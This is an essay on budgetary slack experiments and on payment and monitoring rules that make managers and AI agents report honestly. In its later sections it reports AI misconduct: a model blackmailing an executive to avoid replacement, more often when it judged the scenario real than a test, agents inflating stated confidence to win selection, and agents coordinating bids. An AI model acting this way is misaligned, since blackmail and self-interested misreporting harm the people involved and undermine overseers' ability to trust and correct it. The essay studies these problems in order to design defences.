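For the project that costs 120, the manager can request up to 200. Without a system, a request of 200 might be truthful, so the manager can claim all 80 of the slack and still look honest. If a coarse system shows the superior a range of 100 to 150, the manager can request at most 150 and look honest, keeping 30 of slack and giving up 50. If a precise system shows 110 to 130, the limit is 130, and the manager keeps 10 and gives up 70. A manager who would give up as much as 60 to look honest therefore requests 150 under the coarse system and 200 under the precise one.

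The claim that too much precision backfires now looks weak, because later experiments found the opposite. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018), in *Information system precision and honesty in managerial reporting*, ran a computerised version of the original experiment and found that managers were more honest under a precise system. They traced the earlier result to unusually high honesty in the later rounds among managers with the coarse system. Douthit, Majerczyk and McLuckie Thain (2024), in *Updated Theory and New Evidence on the Effect of Information System Precision*, repeated the original experiment and also found that slack fell as precision rose.

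The trade-off may still be real, because it can either increase or reduce slack. In the example, managers who would pay more than 70 to look honest cut their slack from 30 to 10 when the system becomes precise. Those who would pay less than 50 request 200 under both systems. Only those in between pad more, so the effect on a group depends on how many of them it contains.

Abdel-Rahim and Stevens also found that precision helped less when the system was often wrong. An unreliable system gives a dishonest manager an excuse, since the superior may blame the system when a request doesn't fit the range. Suppose a system picks one of eight narrow ranges, and its errors fall evenly on the seven wrong ones. If it is right 90% of the time, an honest manager will face any particular wrong range 1.4% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the level in the original experiment, this triples to 4.3%, which makes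 the excuse more believable.

### The same manager with a different score

The honesty score becomes hard to interpret when a superior uses the cost range to limit requests. For example, the manager with a lying cost of *k* = 0.025 wants 40 of slack on every project. On a project that costs 120, the superior learns that the cost is between 100 and 140 and refuses to fund anything above 140, which limits the manager's slack to 20.

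| | No system | Requests limited to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 160 | 140 |
| Slack | 40 | 20 |
| Honesty score, using the slack now available | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Honesty score, using the original 80 of available slack | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The superior saves 20, and the manager's attitude to lying hasn't changed. Yet the score falls to zero if the researcher divides by the 20 of slack the manager can still claim, and rises to 0.75 if they keep dividing by 80.

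Hannan and colleagues avoided this problem because their system did not restrict requests, so the available slack stayed the same. Outside the laboratory, a superior with a good cost estimate will often refuse to pay much more than the estimate. Anyone comparing honesty before and after a superior gets such an estimate should report the slack in money and say which maximum slack the honesty score uses.

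### When a check displaces goodwill

Monitoring can also discourage managers from doing the firm favours. In *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty*, Cardinaels (2016) had 186 students request money from a fictitious headquarters to make 500 units. Each unit cost between 4 and 6 lira, and students kept anything they received above the actual cost. For a third of the students, headquarters made a profit whatever cost they reported, and for another third it always made a loss. For the rest, it made a profit only if the reported cost was below 5 lira.

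Half of each group worked under an information system. These students knew that headquarters would check two of their five reports against a range of 0.25 lira either side of the actual cost. Students who reported a cost above the range received a warning and had to report again on a newly drawn cost, but paid no fine.

| Average overstatement (lira per unit) | No system | System |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters always makes a profit | 0.345 | 0.222 |
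| Headquarters always makes a loss | 0.309 | 0.132 |
| The report decides between profit and loss | 0.139 | 0.262 |

Always requesting the maximum would have given an average of about 1. The system worked as intended in the first two groups. Overstatements too large to pass a check fell from 40% of reports to 15%.

Students in the third group had been unusually generous without the system. They reported less than the actual cost 30% of the time, giving up part of their own wage, often to keep headquarters out of a loss. With the system in place, the share of reports at or below the actual cost fell from 55% to 35%. Small overstatements that would pass a check rose from 24 of 155 reports to 62.

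Cardinaels draws on a theory by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, who ran the self-marked test described earlier. They argue that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. It is hard to think of yourself as honest while turning the firm's profit into a loss. But when a check passed anything within 0.25 lira, students may have concluded that padding of this size was acceptable.

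The evidence that the system made the third group worse is fairly weak. The rise from 0.139 to 0.262 has a one-sided p-value of 0.094, which would be about 0.19 in a two-sided test. There is stronger evidence that the system affected this group differently from the other two (p = 0.017).

About half of the reports that the system displaced were generous rather than honest, because they understated the cost. Exactly truthful reports in this group fell from 25% to 15%, and reports below the actual cost fell from 30% to 21%. A student who reports 5.00 when the cost is 5.20 has also made a false statement, but in the average it offsets somebody else's padding.

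### Who decided to monitor

Managers may also take monitoring as an accusation. Abdel-Rahim, Liu and Stevens tested this in *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit?* (2021), with 75 managers and 75 superiors over ten rounds. When the information system was on, the superior saw a range about a quarter of a lira wide that contained the actual cost 90% of the time. A computerised coin flip decided whether the superior had the system in half the sessions, and the superior decided in the rest.

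Each round, the manager prepared two budgets, one for each possibility, and then learned which applied. The superior funded every request, so the system could only expose a manager to disapproval. Participants could not speak to each other, but managers had to hand in the form in person.

| Honesty score | No system | System |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip decided | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| The superior decided | 0.18 | 0.41 |

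Monitoring made managers more honest whether the superior or a coin had chosen it, but its benefit was about a third smaller when the superior had. Managers rated the superior's trust in them at 28 out of 100 if the superior chose monitoring and 58 if the superior declined it. However, this greater trust didn't make them more honest. Without monitoring, they padded about as much when the superior had decided against it as when a coin had.

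The loss of honesty came mostly from managers who scored high on a questionnaire about moral obligation to others. Their honesty score was 0.63 when the system was on because of a coin toss and 0.34 when it was on because the superior chose it. For the other managers, the scores were 0.51 and 0.45. The high scorers also reported feeling less obliged to be honest when the superior made the choice, with an average rating of 49 out of 100 instead of 65. If this is right, a superior who installs controls to catch dishonest managers may lose the goodwill of those who feel most obliged to be honest.

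However, each condition had only 15 conscientious managers, and the difference between the two types of manager was only marginally significant. The main result is stronger, but it also rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.02). Writing both budgets side by side probably made managers think about the system more than they otherwise would have, which could have exaggerated the system's effect.

A superior's choice can also suggest how other managers have behaved. In *Think Twice before Going for Incentives* (Cardinaels and Yin, 2015), superiors could choose a contract that penalised slack. The contract gave managers a reason to tell the truth, but choosing it also suggested that the superior had seen others lie. In the coin-flip experiment, superiors knew nothing about past honesty when they chose, so distrust is the likelier explanation there.

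People may respond better to monitoring if they choose it themselves. Human Resources Online's *When being seen matters* describes a field experiment by the National University of Singapore's business school with more than 34,000 people in nine countries. Over 85% of those offered the choice agreed to monitoring, and honest behaviour increased. Honest people have less to lose by agreeing, so those who opted in may have been more honest to begin with. But because most people opted in, this selection can explain less of the result than it could if only a few had.

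### Explaining a target

Accountability pressure is the expectation that a manager will have to answer for a budget. *The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty* (Chong, Leong and Woodliff, 2021) divides it into three demands: justifying the target when setting it, taking responsibility for it during the year and explaining the result at the end.

Their experiment studies the form of slack where people promise less than they can deliver. Participants played financial analysts. They first practised simple tasks, which showed how much work they could do, then negotiated a target with a supervisor and did the work. The researchers varied whether the supervisor knew what the participant could do and whether the participant had to answer for the target.

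Participants built in the most slack when only they knew their own ability and they did not have to account for the target. When they had the same private information but did have to account for the target, they built in less. This seems reasonable, since someone who promises 80 units and delivers 100 would have to explain the difference at the end of the year.

Chong and colleagues also found that participants under accountability pressure saw themselves as more honest, and that this was associated with less slack. It is hard to say whether perceived honesty reduced the slack, because people who have set an accurate target have good reason to see themselves as honest. The experiment also combined all three demands, so it can't show which of them mattered. An organisation that wants the same result with fewer demands would need to know whether asking for a justification at the start is enough.

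### Reminders and penalties

A reminder takes even less of the manager's time. Yuen, in *Can honesty reminders reduce budgetary slack?*, starts from the same theory as Cardinaels, that people cheat up to the point where they would stop thinking of themselves as honest. If so, reminding them of their own standards should make them cheat less.

Yuen compared reminders with penalties and found strong evidence that reminders reduce slack. Reminders did slightly better than penalties overall, though the difference was only marginally significant, and their advantage was larger when slack paid more. This is surprising if managers simply weigh money against discomfort, because a larger payoff should make reminders easier to ignore. Possible explanations are that the penalty stayed the same while the gain from padding grew, or that a larger gain makes a lie harder to excuse once a manager has thought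 about it.

In a later article from the same research, *Can honesty reminders reduce dishonesty in budgetary slack?*, Cheng, Lim and Yuen (2023) report that penalties reduced slack about as much as reminders did but tended to cause distrust and resentment. They suggest that reminders may therefore cost the firm less. This agrees with the coin-flip experiment, in which managers resented a system even though it could not fine them.

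A reminder probably works best on someone who hasn't been thinking about honesty. Firms set budgets every year, so a manager who pauses over the reminder at first may stop noticing it after a few years.

### Naming a cost

A superior can also state the cost the firm would like to see, without tying pay to it. In *The Behavioral Effect of Cost Targets on Managerial Cost Reporting Honesty*, Newman gave managers no target or a low, moderate or high one. Managers were most honest with a moderate target. Low and high targets had no effect compared with no target, so setting a target never left the firm worse off.

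The project that costs 120 suggests why a mid-range target might work best. With a target of 20, a truthful manager misses by 100, so another 40 of padding hardly matters. With a target of 180, the manager can pad by 60 and still meet it. With a target of 100, a truthful manager misses by only 20, and any padding makes the miss more obvious.

Something similar happened in Cardinaels's experiment. In the third group, headquarters broke even at 5 lira, the middle of the cost range. Without the information system, 44 of the 155 reports fell between 4.80 and 5.00. Adding the system cut this number to 21. A firm that sets a sensible target and then starts checking for padding may lose some of the target's benefit.

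Targets can also hide cost differences between projects, which an average honesty score doesn't show. If the target is 100, a manager whose project costs 60 may treat it as permission to request 100, while one whose project costs 110 may absorb the difference and also request 100. The firm might pay less in total but learn less about which project is cheaper. If it needs the reports to choose between projects, it should check how closely requests follow actual costs as well as how much slack they contain.

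### What monitoring could change in an AI agent

Monitoring seems to affect people in three ways. It can leave less room for lying, appeal to their wish to look honest, and make them resent being distrusted. An allocator checking an AI agent's requests needs to know which of these effects to expect.

A limit on requests works regardless of the agent's motives. The statistical forecaster in Ouyang and colleagues' *TokenCast* experiment is an information system in the accounting sense, and its 82% accuracy lies between the 70% and 90% of the systems in the human experiments. But some of the other 18% of jobs will need more than the top of the forecast range, so a strict limit would cut off agents that had asked for the right amount. Asking for an explanation when a request exceeds the range would be safer.

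Resentment is the least likely of the three to carry over to AI agents in its human form. It seems to have worked by weakening a sense of obligation that conscientious managers already had. We have no good reason to assume that a model feels slighted by being checked, and an agent that starts each job without memory of the last has no past dealings with the allocator to resent.

How a check is explained could still matter. When superiors could refuse requests, the managers in Rankin and colleagues' study were more inclined to see the exchange as a negotiation than as an ethical question. A model told that the allocator suspects it of padding might likewise treat the exchange as a contest, because people often write about such situations that way. To test this, researchers could keep the monitoring the same but explain it to the model as a random draw, a rule for all agents, or a response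 to suspicion of that model. If the model padded more when told it was under suspicion, the explanation would have had an effect like that of resentment, whatever the cause inside the model.

Reminders have mixed effects on models. General appeals to fairness had less effect than explicit bans in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, and prompts stressing honesty barely changed the biased advisers' messages. But *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* reports that praising caution in the prompt reduced confident wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b. A reminder also acts as an instruction to a model, so a better report after one doesn't show that the model already had a standard of honesty to recall.

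Stating a cost target would be riskier with an agent that knows only roughly what it needs. The agent might repeat the target as its estimate, so the allocator would just get its own guess back. Varying the target across similar jobs would reveal this, since an informative estimate should depend on the job rather than the target.

### When a model says it is being tested

The wish to look honest is the hardest of the three effects to judge. The budget experiments isolate it well in people, because showing the superior a range doesn't change anyone's pay. But a model could show the same pattern without that wish. If training rewards reports that look honest to a grader, a model may learn to report more honestly when the situation resembles grading.

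There is evidence that models behave differently depending on whether they say a situation is real or a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and gave it access to compromising information about the executive responsible. In one version, they asked the model to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test.

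Blackmail is very different from padding a budget, and the model is now old. The researchers didn't assign the belief at random, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have affected what it did next. A model's statement that it is being tested is also as hard to verify as any other stated belief. But the gap is large enough that an allocator shouldn't assume an agent will be as honest at work as it is in a test.

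*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* found that test-like prompts made gpt-oss-20b's visible reasoning longer but produced only limited and inconsistent gains in accuracy. An allocator who judged the model's reliability by how careful its reasoning looked would have overrated it in a test.

An average honesty score can overstate how honest an agent is in ordinary work if the agent is more honest when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in the half of its test runs where it mentions being tested and 0.5 in the other half. Its average is 0.7, but if it rarely mentions a test during ordinary work, 0.5 is a better estimate of its honesty there. Researchers should therefore report the two scores separately. Even the lower score may be too high, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

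Human participants also know that they are in an experiment, so budget researchers pay them real money and keep them anonymous. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to use records of routine work to compare its requests with what similar jobs used. This comparison shows whether the agent's reports become less accurate outside the test, though it can't reveal what the agent believed.

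## Allocation and pay rules that reward truth

Monitoring and reminders usually don't make padding less profitable. A firm can instead change which requests it funds, or what it pays for them, so that a manager gains nothing from a false report. Such rules don't depend on a dislike of lying, which makes them attractive for AI agents, whose reluctance to lie is hard to measure. But they have drawbacks, and a rule that works for a single reporter can fail when several compete for a few funding slots.

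### A fixed price for every project

The hurdle contract in Antle and Eppen's model removes the gain from padding by fixing the payment in advance. Suppose the project again brings in 200 and costs anything from 0 to 200, and the firm announces a hurdle of 100. If the manager reports a cost of 100 or less, the firm pays exactly 100 and the manager keeps whatever the project doesn't use. If the reported cost is higher, the firm rejects the project.

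Suppose the cost is 70. The manager receives 100 and keeps 30 whether they report 70, 40 or 95, but would lose the 30 by reporting more than 100. A manager whose cost is 120 could win funding by reporting 100, but would then have to cover the remaining 20. No lie earns a manager more than the truth, but many earn the same, so the firm can rely on the report only to learn which side of the hurdle the cost is on.

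With a hurdle of *h*, the firm funds a share *h*/200 of projects and keeps 200 − *h* on each:

firm's average profit = (*h* ÷ 200) × (200 − *h*)

The firm's average profit is highest at *h* = 100, where it funds half of the projects and keeps 100 on each, for an average of 50 across all projects. The manager keeps an average of 50 on each funded project, or 25 across all projects. The remaining 25 is lost because the rejected half would have produced an average surplus of 50 each. With a hurdle of 150, the firm would fund some of these projects but pay more for all the cheaper ones, and its average profit would fall to 37.5.

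The firm also has to refuse funding when its rule says it will. When a manager reports a cost of 120, the superior may want to make an exception because funding the project would earn 80. If managers come to expect exceptions, those with cheap projects will report 120 too.

### When trust earns more

A trust contract loses no profitable projects, so the firm and the manager share the full average surplus of 100. The firm's part depends on how much the manager takes:

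firm's average profit = 100 × (1 − average slack share)

Trust therefore beats the hurdle only if the average slack share, weighted by the money available in each project, is below one half. The manager who always wants 50 of slack has an average slack share of 0.60 across projects, but takes only 44% of the available money. The firm would earn 56 by trusting this manager, even though the unweighted average is above one half.

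The experiments described so far fall on both sides of the line. The table shows what the firm would earn on this project if its managers took the same share of slack as people did in each experiment.

| Who reported | Slack share | Firm's profit from trust |
|---|---|---|
| Managers whose assistant wanted a truthful budget | 0.38 | 62 |
| Students reporting a private die roll | 0.41 | 59 |
| Managers whose superior saw a likely cost range, after a coin flip | 0.44 | 56 |
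| Managers in the same experiment whose superior saw no range | 0.80 | 20 |
| Managers who kept all the slack | 0.81 | 19 |
| Managers who shared the slack with an assistant | 0.90 | 10 |

These conversions are rough, because the stakes and cost ranges differed and some studies averaged over projects rather than money. Still, at the honesty levels Church and colleagues found in their first experiment, a firm would do far better with the hurdle.

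Douthit and Stevens used the same project, which allows a closer comparison. When managers had to state a cost and didn't know the superior's pay, their slack share was 0.41. At that level of padding, superiors would have earned about 59 if they had funded every request. They actually refused 29% of requests and earned 49, almost the same as the hurdle would have brought. But the refusals weren't necessarily a mistake, since managers might have padded more if they had known every request would be funded.

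A firm can also combine the two contracts by paying whatever the manager requests up to a cap. A manager who takes all the slack requests the cap, so the contract works like a hurdle. A more honest manager requests less, and the firm keeps the difference. If managers take a share *s* of the slack available under the cap, the best cap is 200 ÷ (1 + *s*), and the firm earns 100 ÷ (1 + *s*).

| Slack share | Trust | Hurdle of 100 | Best cap | Profit with that cap |
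|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 50 | 167 | 83 |
| 0.41 | 59 | 50 | 142 | 71 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 50 | 125 | 63 |
| 0.81 | 19 | 50 | 110 | 55 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The calculation assumes a cap doesn't change the share managers take. A manager who always wants 50 in slack would take a larger share when the cap leaves less room. With a cap of 150, the firm would still earn 62.5 from this manager, compared with 56 from trust. The larger risk is that managers see the cap as a sign of distrust, as they did when superiors chose to monitor them.

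### A bonus that depends on the promise

Hurdles and caps deal with inflated costs. Targets that are too low usually result from a bonus for beating them. In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues that tying pay to performance against a target leads both superiors and subordinates to lie when they set it, and gives people a reason to manipulate their results afterwards.

One remedy is to abolish the target and simply pay for output. In 1976, the economist Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, pointed out that this also throws away the forecast. If one factory makes parts for another, the second factory needs to know in advance how many it will get. Weitzman analysed a bonus scheme that Soviet planners had introduced from 1971, which kept the target but paid enterprises more for promising more:

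1. The planners set a tentative target and a tentative bonus.
2. The enterprise chooses its own target. Each unit it adds to the tentative target raises the planned bonus by β, and each unit it removes lowers the bonus by β.
3. After production, the enterprise gains α for each unit above its own target or loses γ for each unit by which it falls short.

The final bonus is therefore:

- tentative bonus + β × (own target − tentative target) + α × (output − own target), if output meets the target
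- tentative bonus + β × (own target − tentative target) − γ × (own target − output), if it falls short

The scheme rewards accurate targets as long as α < β < γ. Soviet guidelines required γ to be at least 30% above β and α to be at least 30% below β.

Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011), in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, used a simple version with real money. Students earned 10 cents for each unit in their target, gained 5 cents for each unit above it and lost 15 cents for each unit below it. Others had an ordinary bonus scheme, which paid $1.35 plus 5 cents for each unit above target. A student who is certain to produce 20 units would earn:

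| Target | Truth-inducing pay | Ordinary bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $2.35 |
| 14 | $1.70 | $1.65 |
| 20 | $2.00 | $1.35 |
| 26 | $1.70 | $1.35 |

The truth-inducing scheme pays a student 10 cents for each unit in the target and 5 cents for each unit produced above it, and deducts 15 cents for each unit short. A student therefore loses 5 cents for each unit the target is below or above actual output. The ordinary bonus, by contrast, pays most when the target is zero.

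Most managers can't be certain of their output. Weitzman shows that an enterprise that maximises its average bonus will choose the target at which:

chance of meeting the target = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

With the students' rates, this is 5 ÷ 10, or one half, so the best target is the median of what the student might produce. If the penalty were 30 cents instead of 15, the best target would be one the student expected to meet 80% of the time. The firm can therefore choose how cautious the target is by changing the rates. Weitzman recommends matching the three rates to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one and the damage from a missing one. A factory that supplies parts to many others should face a high penalty rate, γ.

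The scheme still leaves some reasons to hold back. Managers who dislike risk will choose safer targets than the formula gives. And if planners use this year's output to set next year's terms, an enterprise may produce less to avoid a heavier burden later. Weitzman thought that fixing the terms for several years would reduce this problem but not remove it. Some enterprises also reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure.

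### Truth-inducing pay in the laboratory

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative budgeting*, compared truth-inducing and slack-inducing pay for people who set targets and then carried out a production task. Truth-inducing pay reduced slack when the superior lacked information about how much the participant could produce, but made no significant difference when the superior had that information. People may already avoid setting low targets when their superior knows what they can do, leaving little slack for the pay scheme to reduce.

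Later results were less clear. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) describes an experiment by Waller in which truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only for people indifferent to risk. Weitzman's analysis suggests that this is because a cautious person chooses a target below the median, and researchers count the difference as slack. Stevens also describes a 1991 experiment in which Chow and other colleagues barred participants from setting targets below a limit based on their past performance. This reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay.

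In the data Hobson and colleagues analysed, 104 students translated numbers into letters in five three-minute rounds, setting a target before each one. They were told that the company wanted targets to match forecasts. By the last round, students with the ordinary bonus set targets an average of 41% below the output they expected, compared with 4% for those with truth-inducing pay.

The students then rated how strongly they agreed that setting a budget well below the forecast "would have been unethical". On a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral, students with the ordinary bonus averaged 4.81 and those with truth-inducing pay averaged 3.83, so the group that padded more also disapproved of it more. Hobson and colleagues argue that people notice a moral question when honesty conflicts with their own interest, and that truth-inducing pay removes the conflict.

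With truth-inducing pay, a student who sets a low target loses money, so the low target looks more like a mistake than like cheating. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the pay scheme weakened anyone's morals. A more serious concern, which the experiment didn't test, is what happens if a firm drops the scheme after people have stopped thinking of budgets as a matter of honesty.

Slack also varied widely within the ordinary bonus group. The quarter of students who disapproved of slack most built in 5.6% on average, while the quarter who disapproved least built in 61.8%. Hobson and colleagues suggest that firms may rarely use truth-inducing pay because people with strong moral values don't need it, but a firm can't easily tell who these people are. The students also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had padded heavily had a reason to judge slack leniently.

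A firm may not need a special formula if it uses the same budget to allocate resources and to judge performance. *Using budgets for performance evaluation* reports an experiment in which slack disappeared and effort rose when superiors used budgets in both ways. The likely reason is that a high target attracts resources but is harder to meet. Similarly, an allocator could give an AI agent more work when it claims to be reliable, then judge it against that claim.

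### Pricing a request for computing power

Weitzman notes that the bonus formula also works for cost estimates, for example when a government hires a firm to build an experimental reactor and wants an early forecast of the cost. The same approach could apply to an AI agent's token requests. The allocator would charge the agent β for each thousand tokens requested, refund α for each thousand left unused and charge γ for each thousand used beyond the request. The agent would do best to request an amount that will be enough with probability (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α).

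Suppose an agent pays 1 point per thousand tokens it requests, gets back half a point per thousand it doesn't use, and pays 5.5 points per thousand it uses beyond its request. Its best request is then the amount it expects to be enough 90% of the time. Agents have an honest reason to ask for more than their best guess, but under this rule the allocator doesn't have to decide whether the extra is prudence or padding, because the prices determine how much extra is worth requesting.

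However, prices can't correct an agent's mistaken beliefs. Agents in the TokenCast experiment gave ranges that were far too narrow, and an agent that makes this mistake would still request too little. An agent can also change how many tokens it uses. Weitzman expects managers to work harder when they are about to miss a target, but an agent close to its limit might skip a test or submit unfinished work. The allocator would need to check the quality of the result as well as the token count.

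### Scoring a stated probability

When an agent reports its confidence, the allocator can pay it according to the outcome. In the Confidence Game, only the possible loss of reputation discouraged a false report. A proper scoring rule discourages it directly, because the highest expected score comes from stating one's true probability. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

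score = 1 − (report − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an agent believes it has a 60% chance of success. If it reports 0.6, it scores 0.84 when it succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, an average of 0.76. If it exaggerates and reports 0.8, it scores 0.96 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, an average of 0.72, which is 0.04 lower.

An agent that overstates its belief by *d* lowers its expected payoff by η × *d*², where η is the weight of the score in its total payoff. It therefore loses very little by exaggerating slightly, which doesn't matter if the score is all it can earn. But under top-K selection, a small exaggeration can also win a place. With η = 1, an agent that has to overstate its confidence by 0.2 to reach the cutoff gains from doing so if the place is worth more than 0.04 to it.

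A heavier weight on accuracy reduces this problem without eliminating it. If an agent is 0.02 short of the cutoff, the penalty for the lie is 0.0004 × η. To deter the lie when a place is worth 1, η would have to be at least 2,500. Another agent could be even closer to the cutoff, so no finite weight is large enough for every case.

### What agents did when confidence won a place

Zhou and colleagues tested this on three language models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In each of 200 web searches, six agents competed for two places. The researchers recorded each agent's evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoffs. They compared the change with that in a neutral condition, where the agents simply answered a second time.

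| What the agent could earn | Change in stated confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| The benefit of a place | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The benefit of a place and a proper score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Almost every agent that would have missed out raised its stated confidence enough to win a place. The proper scoring rule reduced the exaggeration by about two thirds, but half of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

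The researchers set both η and the value of a place at 1. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, a lie that won a place never lost the agent more than the place was worth. An agent that cared only about its payoff and knew where the cutoff was should therefore have crossed it every time. Agents that held back may have been reluctant to lie, or they may have misjudged the payoffs or the cutoff.

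The initial confidence was also an unreliable measure of belief. Even in the neutral condition, agents' second answers differed from their first by 0.185 on average. These changes went in both directions, so they can't explain the shift of 0.218, but they make it hard to say how much any one agent misreported.

More accurate beliefs wouldn't solve the problem. When the agents discussed their confidence before reporting it, the error in their beliefs fell by about half. Zhou and colleagues then had a program choose the report that paid each agent the most. With a proper score alone, only 2.5% of searches ended in the selection that honest reports would have produced.

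In a second simulation, six specialist agents diagnosed database faults and competed for two chances to pass on their findings. The success rate was 62.7% when agents reported in their own interest under a proper scoring rule, and 90.7% when the payment rule made honest reporting their best strategy.

### Removing the gain from selection

Zhou and colleagues take one such rule, Compensated Proper Scoring, from earlier work by Boutilier. If a place is worth 1 to an agent, the platform deducts 1 from the agent's payment when it wins one. Winning then leaves the agent no better off, so its report matters only through its score, and it does best by reporting truthfully.

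The platform has to learn the outcome before it can calculate a score, and learning every outcome may be expensive. It can instead audit a random sample of contributions and increase the payments for those to make up for the ones it doesn't audit. If it audits 30% of contributions, it divides each payment by 0.3. An agent with an expected score of 0.76 would receive an average of about 2.53 when audited and nothing otherwise, so its overall average would still be 0.76. The chance of an audit must not depend on the report, and the platform has to audit losing contributions too.

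Zhou and colleagues' own rule, Audited Pivot Scoring, adds a charge for displacing other agents. The idea comes from research on how to pay the heads of a company's divisions. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) worked out payment rules that lead these managers to report accurately to the head of the organisation, who then allocates resources.

Suppose there is one place and a relevant contribution is worth 1. Agent A believes its contribution has a 60% chance of being relevant, and agent B truthfully reports 70%. If A reports 80%, it takes the place. It then receives a credit of 1 if its contribution proves relevant, worth 0.60 on average, but is charged 0.70 for displacing B. A therefore expects to lose 0.10, plus another 0.04 through its score. If A's chance were really 75%, it would gain 0.05 by taking the place, and the platform would also be better off.

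Under both rules, an agent that maximises its average payoff should report its true belief whatever the others report. The displacement charge matters when agents make mistakes. In the example, lying reduces A's average payoff by 0.14 under Audited Pivot Scoring but only 0.04 under Compensated Proper Scoring, so an agent that calculates its payoffs roughly is less likely to lie under Audited Pivot Scoring.

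Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by adding random errors to the payoff estimates in their simulation. Agents changed the selection by misreporting in 18.6% of cases under Compensated Proper Scoring and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Most of the difference remained when the researchers increased the weight on the score to make the two rules' payoffs comparable in size.

### Agents with a calculator

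The researchers also tested the rules on the language models, giving them a tool that listed the expected payoff from each possible report. The tool didn't mark the best option, and the agent made the final choice.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Selections identical to those from honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
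| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated rules worked well, and neither was clearly better. Audited Pivot Scoring led to fewer crossings than the other rule, but its selection matched the honest one less often. Agents also chose the highest-paying report less often under Audited Pivot Scoring (86.7% of cases, compared with 93.7% under the other rule).

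A calculator makes agents more honest only if honest reports earn them more than false ones. With a proper score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff in the experiment with a calculator than in the one without. The calculator probably helped them find the profitable lie, although they also had other information, including their competitors' reports.

These results show that models can pick a good option from a list of payoffs, but not that they understand the rule. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either compensated rule without the calculator, so an agent that has to work out the consequences itself might still assume that high confidence wins.

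### Where the guarantee ends

The platform has to know what a place is worth to an agent. If its estimate is wrong, getting a place still carries some benefit, and agents close to the cutoff can again gain by lying. In the simulation, a 5% error reduced the share of selections that matched those made under honest reporting from 100% to 46.5% under Audited Pivot Scoring, and to about 15% under Compensated Proper Scoring.

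How hard this is to satisfy depends on what the agent gains. A developer who rewards agents during training for being selected knows the size of the reward and can cancel it. But if a client has told an agent to win as much work as possible, the platform has no obvious way to quantify that goal. The payment also has to matter to the agent, because points that affect neither its training nor its instructed goal may not influence what it reports.

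Rare audits keep the average payment correct but make individual payments erratic. With an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in the web searches and 30 times as high in the database task. The platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The guarantee assumes that agents care only about averages, so it may not hold for an agent that avoids risk. It also covers only the current round, and an agent may behave differently if its report affects later ones.

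Agents could also collude. In the earlier example, suppose A has a 75% chance and B has a 70% chance. If both report honestly, A wins and pays 0.70 for displacing B. If B reports only 0.20, A pays 0.20 and saves 0.50. With η = 1, B's score falls by 0.25, so the pair gains 0.25, which they could share by taking turns. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion for future work.

Models can coordinate in this way, at least with encouragement. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it, so there was no cutoff to cross. When the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the resource, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net gain rises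 to 0.9.

When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the equilibrium. The researchers then told them that the game would last ten rounds and that they would all gain if everyone bid less. The agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. But the prompt had also advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish anyone who exploited it, so the experiment shows that they could follow such a plan, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

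In larger groups, agents that could see only the total of the bids didn't reach the cooperative result. An allocator might therefore reduce the risk of collusion by keeping individual reports private. This would conflict with using Zhou and colleagues' calculator, which worked out payoffs from the competing reports. The allocator could instead explain that a truthful report pays best whatever the others report, but this would work only if the agents believed it.

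### Whether models notice a profitable lie

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, the matching study mentioned earlier, gives some idea of how models respond when nobody calculates the payoffs for them. In each market, five agents built on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash each ranked five possible partners, and they knew everyone's true preferences. The researchers compared several pairing procedures and counted a ranking as truthful only if it matched the agent's preferences exactly.

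Under one procedure, deferred acceptance, an agent applies to its favourite partner first, and each partner holds its best applicant until a better one applies. An agent loses nothing by trying its favourites first, so a truthful ranking is always its best choice. A modified version gives applicants better matches overall but sometimes rewards a false ranking. The table compares the models with people who used the same two procedures in an earlier experiment.

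| Procedure | Models ranking truthfully | People ranking truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, where lying never pays | 95% | about 55% |
| Modified version, where lying sometimes pays | 87% | about 70% |

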